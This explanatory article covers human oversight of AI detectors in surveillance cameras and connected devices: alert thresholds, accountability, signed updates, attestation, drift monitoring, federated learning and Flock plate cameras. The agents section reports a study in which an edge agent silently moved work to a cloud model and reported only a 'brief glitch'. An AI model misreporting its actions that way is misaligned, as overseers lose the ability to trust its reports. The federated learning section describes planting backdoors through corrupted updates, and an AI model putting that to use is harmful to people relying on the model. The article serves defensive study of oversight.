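# Human oversight of AI in surveillance cameras and other connected devices

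## AI in surveillance devices and what it means to oversee it

For most of their history, surveillance cameras only recorded, and people looked at the recording if something had gone wrong. Many cameras, doorbells and roadside sensors now run or send data to artificial intelligence (AI) software that detects people, vehicles, faces or number plates and reports them. These devices belong to the Internet of Things (IoT), the everyday and industrial objects that connect to a network and can send data or receive commands. Human oversight of such a system means that named people can understand, check, override and stop it, and that they actually use that ability.

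The change came about because video became cheap to collect long before it became cheap to watch. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2019) cites an industry study that implies there were around 40 million surveillance cameras in the United States in 2014, and notes that nobody views most of the footage. People also struggle to keep watching closely. Stanley quotes Justice Department experts who warned that most people's attention to a monitor falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes, whereas a model can process the video from every camera all night.

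Vocabulary and law have lagged behind surveillance technology. Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner who later joined the board of a facial recognition company, argues in *Policing, AI and the New Surveillance Relationship* (2025) that many devices people still call closed-circuit television are networked computers that are not on a closed circuit. He adds that police increasingly depend on footage from private doorbells and dashboard cameras. Yet the UK's statutory code for surveillance cameras covers systems that the police and local authorities operate, and does not address how police may share, keep and use the images that citizens record.

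### From image to action

In a hypothetical example, a camera watches the yard of a freight depot at two in the morning. Its sensor captures a frame, which the software receives as a grid of numbers. A model, which is a program whose settings come from training on labelled examples, then processes the frame. Running a trained model on new input is called inference. The model outputs a score, say 0.87 for "person", and the system compares it with a threshold, the level above which it reports a detection. If the threshold is 0.80, the system sends an alert that it has detected a person, files a searchable record, or does both. A guard opens the alert, looks at the picture and calls the police, who arrive and stop a man.

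Systems that identify people or vehicles also compare each face or number plate with a watchlist, which US police often call a hot list. In these systems, the score measures how closely the face or plate matches an entry on the list.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) distinguish four steps that are easily confused: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They want an auditable chain from the source data to the final effect. At the depot, the score is a prediction and the alert works as a recommendation. The guard decides, and the officers execute. If the guard forwards every alert without reading it, whoever set the alert threshold is in practice making the decision.

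Suppose the software scores ten frames a second and wrongly flags one empty frame in 100,000. That produces eight or nine false alerts per camera per day, or about 1,700 a day across 200 cameras. A guard who spent a minute on each would need almost 29 hours. Real products can reduce the total by merging neighbouring frames into single events, but a higher threshold for raising an alert still means fewer false alerts and more real intruders who go unreported.

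Checking alerts is only one part of overseeing a camera, because the guard sees only the alerts that the model sends. A careful guard can reject a false alert but cannot catch an intruder whom the model scored at 0.6, since a score that low triggers no alert. The guard also doesn't review the searchable records. An entry that a white van came in at 02:10 alerts nobody that night, but somebody may search for it a year later for a purpose that nobody had in mind when the camera captured the image.

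### Why the work moves onto the device

An edge device does some of its computing on the device itself rather than in a distant data centre, or "cloud". Sending pictures to a data centre for processing delays an intruder alarm, which makes it less useful. It also uses bandwidth, since a single video stream of four megabits a second adds up to about 43 gigabytes a day. Mats Thulin, who directs AI and analytics at the camera maker Axis Communications, told Grant Powell in an interview for the British computing institute BCS that computing needs, bandwidth and cost decide where the analysis runs. Advanced analysis once required servers, but cameras are now powerful enough to do much of it themselves.

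Privacy is another reason to process footage on or near the camera. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, raw surveillance footage is personal data, and an operator that sends it to an outside cloud company needs a legal basis and a data-processing agreement. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) observes that many deployments do not meet all the requirements, and describes a system that keeps the footage on the device. An accelerator chip attached to a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, detects objects. A small language model on the same board turns the detections into a sentence, and only that sentence leaves the device. This protects people's privacy but makes it harder to protect them from false reports, because a guard who receives only the words "person near the north fence" cannot tell whether they are true.

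Few systems do all their analysis on the camera or all of it elsewhere. Thulin describes hybrid arrangements, in which the camera does basic detection and servers or the cloud do the harder analysis, and expects them to remain. Many products sold as AI cameras therefore do part of their AI work somewhere else. Even when inference is local, the model may come from elsewhere. *YUTELA* (2026), a design for detecting unusual events at many sites, runs inference on computers at each site and gives every camera its own model, but adapts those models centrally after installation. The events it flags as unusual at a site therefore depend partly on a training process that the guard there has never seen.

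### In, on and over the loop

The terms for a person's role in such a system usually refer to a "loop". DiNapoli explains in *The End of the Loop* (2026), a law article on military AI, that a loop is a decision-making process. Writers use these terms so loosely that Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the terminology "vexingly ambiguous". Two official documents give workable definitions but disagree on one term.

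A human is in the loop when each decision takes effect only after a person approves it. At a depot, for example, the siren sounds only after a guard has looked at the camera image and pressed a key. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes this as human intervention in every decision cycle, and adds that in many cases it is neither possible nor desirable.

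With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but the human supervises it and can take over. For example, a number-plate camera at a staff car park might raise the barrier for every listed vehicle while an attendant watches the entries and can hold the barrier down. The Commission also includes in this role the ability to intervene while engineers are still designing the system.

Usage of "over the loop" varies. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission treats it as another name for "on the loop". The European Commission describes a separate, outer role, "human in command", with the power to oversee the system's whole activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. People who oversee cameras need a term for that role, and "over the loop" is most useful with this meaning.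 A hospital board is over the loop when it decides whether to allow face recognition at the entrances, limits the watchlist to missing patients, and ends the trial after six months.

The PDPC's method for choosing a position for a given use is to weigh how severe and how probable a harm would be. One of its examples is the ride-hailing company Grab, which lets software make more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute because nobody could review them in time and a poor allocation does little harm. By the same reasoning, a camera that counts shoppers can run without a reviewer, but a face match that sends officers towards someone calls for one because the harm can be grave and hard to reverse.

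Human oversight of an AI system does not necessarily improve its decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection watchdog, calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. Findings about radiologists may not apply to security guards, but the EDPS also cites an example from policing. Police in Durham, England, used a tool that graded suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody but frequently followed the tool.

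The person overseeing a system may also lack the authority to overrule it. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) calls for oversight that is clearly defined, documented and proportionate to the risk. According to the law firm DLA Piper, one question on the checklist is whether operators of automated systems may override, suspend or disregard the output. The firm contrasts this with projects that have a person in the loop on paper but give that person little time or information in practice. *LAAF* (2026), a review of research on accountability for AI applications, found that much of this work invokes human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

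In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They divide it into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as the depot guard does. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over weeks and changes the model, the task or the staffing. Someone at this layer could sample footage below the alert threshold and find the intruders who never triggered an alert. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Without the other two layers, a depot with an attentive guard would keep making the same mistakes.

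### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Many governments and campaigners accepted the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) provided a philosophical one. It starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper allows that mechanism to include machines, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

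One condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For the facts, the paper adapts a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Applied to a camera, the test requires that the system would report a person in the yard if somebody were there and would not if nobody were. A system can do well on past footage and still fail this test, because its model may be relying on the wrong feature. The paper retells the case of a classifier that seemed to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. The test tolerates some error, so people still have to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

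To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to reasons as well as facts. If the depot starts a night shift, a person in the yard at two in the morning should no longer trigger an alarm. A system that meets the condition adjusts to this change, either by following a schedule or by letting a manager reset it. A detector that keeps reporting the night shift as intruders fails the condition, even if it detects people with perfect accuracy.

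Tracing, the other condition, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who can understand what the system does and its possible effects, and can recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that in practice this person needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically feasible to act. Naming someone after an accident therefore does not satisfy the condition unless that person understood the system and could influence it.

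A system can fail this condition even when everyone acts in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The same can happen when engineers know that a detector fails in heavy rain but the guards have never heard of the problem.

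The account has limits that matter for surveillance. It allows that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. An employer who knowingly used a camera to single out union organisers might meet both conditions. The account also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. Kozlovski argues further that reasons can conflict without making any one option the best. Setting the depot's threshold, for example, means weighing missed burglaries against police stops of innocent people, and there is no common scale for the two.

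### The parties and six questions

Control over a single camera is usually divided among several parties. The maker builds the device and its basic software, and a separate supplier may provide the model that does the detecting. The word "vendor" covers whichever company supplies the device or its software, and that company usually keeps remote access to it. An installer chooses the position and angle, and often the first settings. The operator, such as a police force or a school district, uses the device for its own purposes; EU law calls it the deployer and gives it duties of its own. The site may belong to someone else, such as a landlord who controls the wall and the electricity. Outside users, for example police from another town, may receive alerts or search the records. The people recorded usually control nothing and may not know that the camera runs a model.

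Six questions bring out how these parties divide the power in any particular case.

1. Who decides what the model looks for? This takes in the targets, the watchlist and the threshold. An operator that never changes the factory settings has left the decision to the vendor.
2. Who receives the output? An alert may go to a guard, to the vendor's own staff, or straight to the police.
3. Who may view the footage or search the records? A useful answer includes an audit log, which records who viewed, searched or changed what, when, and for what stated reason.
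4. Who can change the software? Whoever sends updates can alter what the device does after the operator has approved it, and the operator may need a technical check such as remote attestation to learn which software is running.
5. Who can switch it off? Cutting the power, disabling one AI feature and ending an outside user's access are separate acts, and they may need separate people.
6. Who answers for harm?

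The last question needs the most care because accountability is easily confused with related ideas. *LAAF* objects to treating it as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability. Publishing an error rate, for example, informs the public but doesn't oblige anyone to fix the problem. Kozlovski distinguishes being answerable, or able to explain a decision, from being accountable, or a fit target for blame or sanction. In camera systems, these roles can fall to different people. After a wrongful stop at the depot, the guard is the obvious person to blame, but perhaps only the model supplier can explain why an empty coat on a fence scored 0.87.

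### The accountability gap and the problem of many hands

An accountability gap exists when harm occurs but no party both had the power to prevent it and has to answer for it. The idea comes from the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but they lack control over an autonomous machine whose behaviour they cannot foresee. On this argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do.

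That argument is weaker than it seems for most cameras, because a maker that cannot foresee which coat on which fence will produce a false alert still knows that false alerts will happen and can measure roughly how often. Kozlovski notes that philosophers dispute whether true responsibility gaps are possible at all. The more common difficulty is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one of them seems responsible for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which draws on Helen Nissenbaum's work, describes this problem at several levels. No single person in a software company is responsible for every development decision. Separate groups within the company write separate modules, which often depend on other firms' code. Machine learning adds people who collect data, train many versions of a model and choose among them. *Mapping the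 AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the same dispersal between organisations, across development, deployment and operation.

Suppose the false alert at the depot had several ordinary causes. The installer pointed the camera towards a road, so headlights swept the fence. The model supplier had never tested for moving glare. The maker set a low default alert threshold to avoid missing intruders, and the operator kept it. The guard had forty alerts waiting. If any one of these had been different, the police might not have come. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons why nobody in such a chain may notice the danger in time. Companies don't share what they know about risks, probably to protect commercial confidentiality; a company may not know that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only when several companies' products work together.

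The same work argues that responsibility remains, and proposes to allocate it according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without reducing the duties of the organisation that uses the system. At the depot, the installer would be responsible for testing the camera's view at night, the supplier for disclosing the conditions in which its model fails, and the operator for the threshold and for having enough guards. Each party's responsibility can then be clear even though control is shared, provided that the parties settle their duties before anything goes wrong.

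Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven divide such duties between user and designer. They argue that a pilot must check before a flight whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let the pilot do their duty, and that the designers must make this check reasonably easy. By the same principle, the operator of a camera system must find out before installation whether it can correct and stop the system, and the vendor must build and document the product so that the operator can find out.

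Assigning someone a duty doesn't ensure that they can carry it out. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A contract can make the guard responsible for every alert without reducing the queue of forty alerts waiting for review. Duties have to match what each party can actually do, and that can change after the contract is signed. If the vendor replaces the model a month later, the installer's night-time test no longer describes the system in the yard.

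## Monitoring and updating a model on thousands of devices

A company with thousands of cameras has to check remotely which model each one runs and whether that model still works, and has to replace models remotely too. Its staff can't walk outside to see whether each camera was right, as a guard at one depot can. This section uses an invented example in which a vendor has sold 10,000 cameras with a person detector to the operators of 400 warehouses, depots and yards. The vendor trains and updates the model, and guards at each site deal with the alerts.

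### An inventory of models

The vendor first needs a list of all deployed cameras, with each one's hardware, software and model versions, threshold, and time of last contact. The list might show that 9,400 cameras run the current model, 450 run the previous one, 120 run something older and 30 have not reported for a month. If police stop an innocent man after an alert, an investigator can use the list to find which model and threshold produced the alert, provided that the vendor kept the entry for that date.

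*A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things*, by Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, describes a component called a status tracker that monitors devices and manages their updates. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the design in 2021. One part of the tracker runs on the device and reports its hardware and software. The other part runs on a server, announces new versions, can start updates remotely, and shows which devices still lack them. The design leaves open who runs the server. If only the vendor does, a depot manager has to ask the vendor which model the yard's cameras are running.

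The list would be much harder to use with systems such as YUTELA, the multi-site design described earlier, which gives every camera its own model. A fleet of this size would have 10,000 models, and testing one would reveal little about the others.

### Signed updates and secure boot

Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution". Anyone who controls the update channel can change what all 10,000 cameras do, and intruders have broken into a camera vendor's systems before. The main protection is a digital signature. The vendor signs each update with a secret key, and every camera stores a matching public key that it can use to check that the update came from the vendor and has not been altered.

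The vendor signs a manifest, a short file that specifies which devices the update is for, where to fetch the files, and how to recognise the correct ones. An IETF working group called SUIT, for Software Updates for Internet of Things, is standardising the format. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), the group's June 2026 draft, sets out five steps. The camera verifies the signature on the manifest, checks that the manifest applies to this type of device, fetches the files, installs them, and verifies the result. The camera rejects a forged manifest at the signature check, before downloading anything else. Somebody who breaks into the download server can therefore withhold updates but cannot substitute a false one. The format is not yet a finished standard. The IETF's *Software Updates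 for Internet of Things (suit)* page lists it in the editor's queue, waiting for another document that it cites.

Secure boot repeats the check each time the camera starts. A small program in permanent memory verifies the next program before running it, and that program verifies the one after. If an intruder opens the housing and rewrites the storage, the camera won't start or will fall back to an earlier version. The chain has to include the model file. If it stops at the operating system, someone with access to the storage could replace the model and the camera would start as usual.

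A signature shows where a model came from, but the vendor can sign a bad model. The vendor therefore sends a new model to 100 cameras, waits a week, sends it to 1,000, and only then sends it to the rest. A small stage can miss a rare fault. If the model fails on one camera in 500, perhaps those with a particular lens, a random 100 cameras have only an 18% chance of including one that fails. A random 1,000 have an 86% chance.

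Engineers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. Someone will probably notice within a day if alerts double across the first 100 cameras, but if alerts halve, engineers cannot tell from the count whether the new model is raising fewer false alerts or missing people. The vendor could run the old and new models on the same frames for a week and have people review the frames where the models disagree. Running both models roughly doubles the computing load on each camera.

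Rollback means returning to the earlier version. In the 2021 architecture, devices keep the old software as a backup in case the new software does not start or work properly. An attacker might try to reinstall an old, correctly signed version with a known security hole, so each manifest carries a sequence number that the device checks to avoid going backwards. A device may still fall back by itself when the newest version fails. But if a new model starts normally and then misses everyone in a dark coat, the camera cannot detect the failure. Somebody at the vendor has to notice, decide to go back, and issue the old model again under a higher sequence number.

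So far the vendor decides everything alone, but site operators can share in the decision. The 2021 architecture by Moran and colleagues describes devices in critical infrastructure that reject an update unless both its author and the device's operator have signed it. *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) proposes milder controls. A device can wait for local permission or for a set hour, and each update can carry a priority number. A depot could accept urgent security fixes at once and hold new detection features for review. But these controls are optional, and the update's author sets the priority, so a vendor could present a new feature as urgent. Requiring approval can also delay security fixes. If half the 400 operators need a month to sign one, roughly half the fleet runs with a known flaw for that month.

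### What remote attestation proves

The inventory relies on what the cameras report, and a camera with altered software could report whatever version the vendor expects. Remote attestation is meant to detect such alterations. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. The attester, here the camera, produces evidence about its own software. Typically it computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of a file changes, and signs it with a key in protected hardware. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, such as the hashes of approved versions, under a policy set by the verifier's owner. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. In the invented fleet, the relying party could be a depot server that accepts alerts only from cameras that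 have passed.

Measurement has to start with something hard to alter. In one example from the RFC, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that starts everything else. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system before starting it, and the chain can continue to the application. On a surveillance camera, it should also cover the model and its settings, because someone who raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 changes what the guards see without touching the software.

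Passing the check shows that a particular camera was running particular, approved software when it took the measurement, but not that the software works well. Birkholz and colleagues describe devices in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the verifier's policy defines that value. If the vendor has approved a model that fails to detect people in wheelchairs, every camera that runs it will pass. The check also cannot show whether a guard reads the alerts or whether someone has turned the camera towards a neighbour's window.

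It also matters who runs the verifier. In one use case in the RFC, a manufacturer keeps its model secret, possibly from its own customers, by releasing it only to devices that pass attestation. This protects the manufacturer and makes independent inspection harder. A depot that wants its own assurance needs a verifier that it or an outside auditor controls. Even then, the reference values usually come from the manufacturer, so the depot learns only that the camera runs what the manufacturer published. It has to test separately what the model does.

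The reference values used for attestation have to be updated with each new model. If the vendor releases a model and nobody adds its hash, up to 10,000 properly updated cameras will fail the check. Moran and Takayama propose including a standard software identifier in the manifest so that the verifier's records can be updated with each release.

### Detecting drift without correct answers

A camera can pass all these checks and still become less accurate. This loss of accuracy, called drift, happens when conditions move away from those in the training data, for example when snow covers the yard, the nights lengthen, the depot issues new reflective jackets, or a technician fits a replacement camera with a different sensor. To measure drift directly, the vendor would need a set of frames labeled with the correct answers, but nobody labels the daily output of 10,000 cameras.

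Some signals are very easy to collect, such as the average brightness of the picture, the spread of the scores and the number of alerts per day. They show that something has changed, but only some changes harm a model, as Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. The first snow, for example, alters every outdoor picture but may not make the detector any worse. If a monitor raises an alarm every time the weather changes, staff will soon ignore it.

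The D3M method monitors a model by measuring disagreement between slightly different versions of it. The developers train a detector whose last layer has a range of plausible settings, from which they can draw many versions. These mostly agree on familiar pictures and tend to differ on pictures where the model has become unreliable. To find out what is normal, the developers take many batches of held-out footage. For each batch, they draw several versions, calculate the share of frames on which each version disagrees with the main model, and keep the largest share. Once the camera is in use, it computes the same figure for new footage and gives a warning if the figure reaches the top α of the normal values, where α is the rate of false warnings the developers will accept.

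Suppose α is 5% and the largest disagreement in a normal batch stays below 6% of frames in 95 batches out of 100. A foggy week with 11% disagreement then triggers a warning. But if all 10,000 cameras run the test once a week, about 500 will give false warnings each week. Setting α to 0.1% reduces that to about ten, but the monitor will then miss more real problems.

D3M suits edge devices because, once the camera is installed, it needs no labels or training data, only the model and some extra arithmetic. However, it can miss mistakes that all the versions share. The versions differ only in the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their answers less varied, and the method adds randomness to compensate. If fog prevents the earlier layers from detecting a person, all the versions may classify the yard as empty. The mathematical guarantees also hold only under assumptions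 about how conditions change.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on heart disease records, general image collections, tissue slides and hospital admissions. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) describes detectors for drift in radio data. Their F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect detector, reached 0.94 for models that locate devices by their signals and 1.00 for models that spot anomalies on a wireless link. Neither study used surveillance footage, so a camera vendor would have to measure how much drift such a monitor catches in the vendor's own scenes.

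### Auditing the frames that nobody saw

At some point, people have to review the footage themselves. Suppose they check n randomly chosen clips and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For 300 clean clips, the bound is 1%, so the vendor may claim an error rate below 1% but nothing stronger. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean clips, or 50 hours of viewing if each lasts a minute. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that the reviewers are always right, but people tire quickly of watching video. If they miss one error in five, 300 apparently clean clips support only a claim of an error rate below 1.25%.

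Even a correct bound can mislead, because people are rare in most footage. The fleet records 14.4 million one-minute clips a day. Suppose that one in 1,000 shows a person and that the detector misses a fifth of those. It then misses 2,880 clips a day, but these make up only 0.02% of the clips it does not flag. A random sample of 300 unflagged clips would contain no people 94% of the time, and the vendor could truthfully report an error rate below 1% even though the detector misses a fifth of the clips that show people.

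Staged tests measure the miss rate better. Staff walk through the yards at known times, and the vendor counts how many walks produce an alert. If 300 walks at randomly chosen sites all produce alerts, the vendor can claim a miss rate below 1% for people who move and dress like the staff, in the weather of the test. Reviewers can also concentrate on clips that scored just under the threshold, where misses are most likely. This will find more errors, but the sample is not random, so the 3/n rule no longer applies to the whole fleet.

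All of this depends on the unflagged clips being kept. Some cameras may discard every frame in which the model found nothing, to save storage or protect privacy. The vendor then learns of a miss only if something else reveals it, such as a burglary. It can calculate what share of the alerts were correct, but not what share of the people who passed the camera were detected. Raising the detection threshold will usually make a larger share of the alerts correct but also cause the camera to miss more people, and the vendor can measure only the first effect.

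The remedy is to keep a small random sample of all clips. Keeping one clip in 10,000 yields 1,440 clips a day across the whole fleet, which take up as much storage as a single camera streaming all day. The loss of privacy is harder to measure. The vendor would keep pictures of people whom the model did not flag, so the sample needs an early deletion date, very few viewers and a ban on other uses. A device that sends out only text descriptions would need an exception for these clips, or a reviewer who checks them on site.

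### Federated learning and its hidden updates

Once the vendor has found drift, it needs to retrain the model, and the most useful footage is on its customers' cameras. Federated learning uses that footage without collecting it. The vendor sends the current model to the cameras, and each camera trains its copy on local footage and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers. A server averages these changes, applies them to the shared model and sends the updated model back to the cameras for another round. The training may still need labels. Guards supply some when they dismiss false alerts, but nobody labels the people a camera missed, so this feedback could push the model towards ever fewer alerts.

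Keeping the footage on the camera does not by itself keep it private. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, review attacks that reconstruct training images from the changes a device sends. Secure aggregation protects against a server that might try this. The cameras disguise their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total. Take three cameras whose changes to one internal number are 1, 2 and 30. The first and second agree on a secret 5, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The second and third do the same with 8, and the first and third with 4. The server receives 10, 5 and 18. These add up to 33, the correct total, but the server cannot work out the three original values. (Real systems use far larger random numbers.)

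The 30 could have come from a camera that somebody had tampered with. A corrupted update can make the shared model worse in general or plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model fail only on particular inputs, such as images of a person wearing a certain pattern. An engineer who saw the three original values would at least ask about the 30, but the server cannot read those values, so it cannot inspect them. Sen and Dasgupta describe this as a trade-off between privacy and security.

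One defence is to take the median of the updates (here 2) instead of the average (here 11), so that one extreme value has little influence. But the server needs the individual values to do that, and a camera that hasn't been tampered with can also send extreme values. A camera at the only site with deep snow would send unusual updates, and the median would discard what the model needed to learn from them. The vendor could instead total the updates in groups of 50 cameras and compare the groups. Smaller groups make a corrupted update easier to trace but give each customer less privacy. Or the cameras could add random noise to their updates, which blurs private details but can make the model less accurate.

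The aggregation could also run inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor. Software there could check each update without the vendor's staff seeing it. This slows the work, some of these environments leak information through side effects such as timing, and many small chips lack one. Attestation before each round can confirm that a camera runs the approved training software, but not that the scene in front of the lens is genuine. The easiest check is to test the combined model on a fixed set of labelled pictures. This doesn't require seeing individual updates and would catch a general loss of accuracy, but probably not a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test pictures.

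Puppala (2026), in *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*, simulated a combination of such checks for add-on devices in vehicles, using synthetic data representing 240 devices over 180 days. The system examines the size and direction of each update, its effect on a test set, and the condition of the device that sent it. When a fifth of the participating devices were hostile, the system detected 84.2% of intrusions made through software updates. Puppala states that the results do not establish how the system would perform in the field.

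### Devices that are offline, abandoned or too small

Some of the 30 silent cameras may simply have lost their connection. A technician can bring the update on a USB stick, because the signature protects it however it is delivered. Attestation is harder because a camera that cannot reach the verifier gets no result. The operator has to decide beforehand whether to accept alerts from an unchecked camera or do without them. *A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing* (Alagappan, 2026) presents a design for factories that has not yet been tested in practice. It holds that controls must keep working through a disconnection without blocking local operations. For a camera, this would mean storing the audit log on the device and delivering it later. People could then use the log to reconstruct what happened, but not to intervene at the time.

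Device age is a harder problem. Alagappan estimates that factory equipment lasts 20 to 30 years and data platforms three to five. Cameras may not last as long as factory machines, but they can still be in use after the vendor has lost interest in them. A legal duty to supply updates doesn't help once no company is left to carry it out. In their 2021 architecture, Moran and colleagues list fixes for discontinued products and bankrupt vendors among the problems that standards bodies can't fully settle.

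If the vendor disappears along with its signing key, secure boot prevents anyone from installing a repaired model, because the cameras reject anything not signed with that key. An operator can guard against this before buying by asking for its own signing key or having a third party hold a copy of the vendor's. Once the key is lost, the operator can only take the camera off the internet, switch off the detector and use the camera as a plain recorder, or buy a new one.

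A camera that runs a model usually has enough computing power to verify signatures, but the door contacts and motion sensors in the same system may not. The SUIT draft allows a device to verify the full signature once and then use a check that takes less computation at each later start, if it can protect the key for that check. Sen and Dasgupta describe tiered systems in which small sensors have light protection and a more capable gateway does the demanding work. The gateway can control which messages it accepts from a sensor, but it cannot verify the sensor's software if the sensor produces no evidence of what it is running.

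### Language-model agents across cloud and edge

A detector only produces a score, but a language-model agent can plan steps and carry them out with software tools. At a depot, it might read alerts from several cameras, send an unclear scene to a larger model in the cloud, and lock a gate. The people overseeing the agent then have to trace its decisions across the cameras, a computer on the site and a cloud service.

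*Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of systems that combine several language-model components, from a search that ended in March 2026. Researchers had evaluated 29 of the systems on physical hardware, but only seven studies made actions or data sharing depend on a check of policy, privacy, authorisation, safety or risk. Many of the systems kept data on local devices to protect privacy, but only two studies measured privacy directly. One of the two tested a system that blurs or redacts data before sharing it. The system complied with its privacy policies almost perfectly and took about three seconds, a delay that could matter for an intruder alarm but hardly would for a daily report.

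The evidence is also hard to check or build on. Six of the 45 studies released code or data. Just 15 removed parts of their system to see what each contributed, so most of the studies don't show how much a safety check or approval step helped. Only three focused on keeping agents reachable and their memory consistent, and none tested this under the broken connections that mobile and industrial devices face.

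*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how a broken connection affects oversight. The agents in the study ran on a desktop computer, a phone and a mini PC, and controlled lights, switches and other home devices. When the researchers cut the phone's Wi-Fi, the phone took 35.7 seconds to reconnect by another route. During that time, its agent could not receive commands or deliver logs, and nobody could monitor it. Nearly all of the delay came from the network connection. The messaging software reconnected in about nine milliseconds, so improving the agent's software would have done little to shorten the gap.

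In another test, the phone's agent received more sensor data than its local model could handle. The software switched to a cloud model without notifying anyone, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". Messages between the agents looked the same, and only a capture of the network traffic revealed the switch. A depot that had promised its staff to analyse everything on site could break that promise in the same way without knowing it.

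Speed limits what a supervisor can do even when the connection holds. Zhan and colleagues measured an average of 117 milliseconds from an agent's command to the confirmed change in a device. A door lock takes about half a second to move, so an automatic monitor could still intervene, but a person could not. If a person must approve locking a gate, the system has to wait for that approval before it sends the command. For all 100 commands that the researchers audited, the logs recorded a sender, a time and an action, but nothing in the standard set-up verified the sender, so the record was reliable only if every agent identified itself correctly.

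Moghaddam and colleagues found no agreement on what each layer of such a system should be able to explain, or on how to audit a decision that crosses layers. *Agentic IoT* (2026), a survey of agents in connected devices, warns that accountability suffers when agents take physical actions based on reasoning nobody can understand, and calls for realistic shared test environments. An investigator trying to explain why the depot's gate locked would need the camera's score, the question sent to the cloud, the answer and the command to the lock. Three companies may hold those records, and nobody may be able to match them unless the records share an event number.

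## Flock's licence-plate cameras and who may search them

Flock Safety's cameras read the licence plates of passing cars and can alert officers within seconds. The Atlanta company keeps records from thousands of agencies in one searchable system, which saves American police from having to match scattered records. Much of the trouble has come from people who looked up a car later without a proper reason.

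### What a camera records and how far a search reaches

A Flock camera is a small, usually solar-powered device on a roadside pole. It photographs each passing vehicle, and software reads the plate and notes visible features such as make, colour and bumper stickers. The camera sends this record, with the place and time, to Flock's servers over the mobile phone network. If the plate is on a hot list, nearby officers get an alert. Records of other vehicles also stay in the database, where officers can find them later by plate number or a description of the vehicle.

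Flock has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, scans 20 billion plates a month and has 140,000 active users, according to company figures in *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), the Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of a Washington Post investigation. That averages about 5,500 scans a day per camera.

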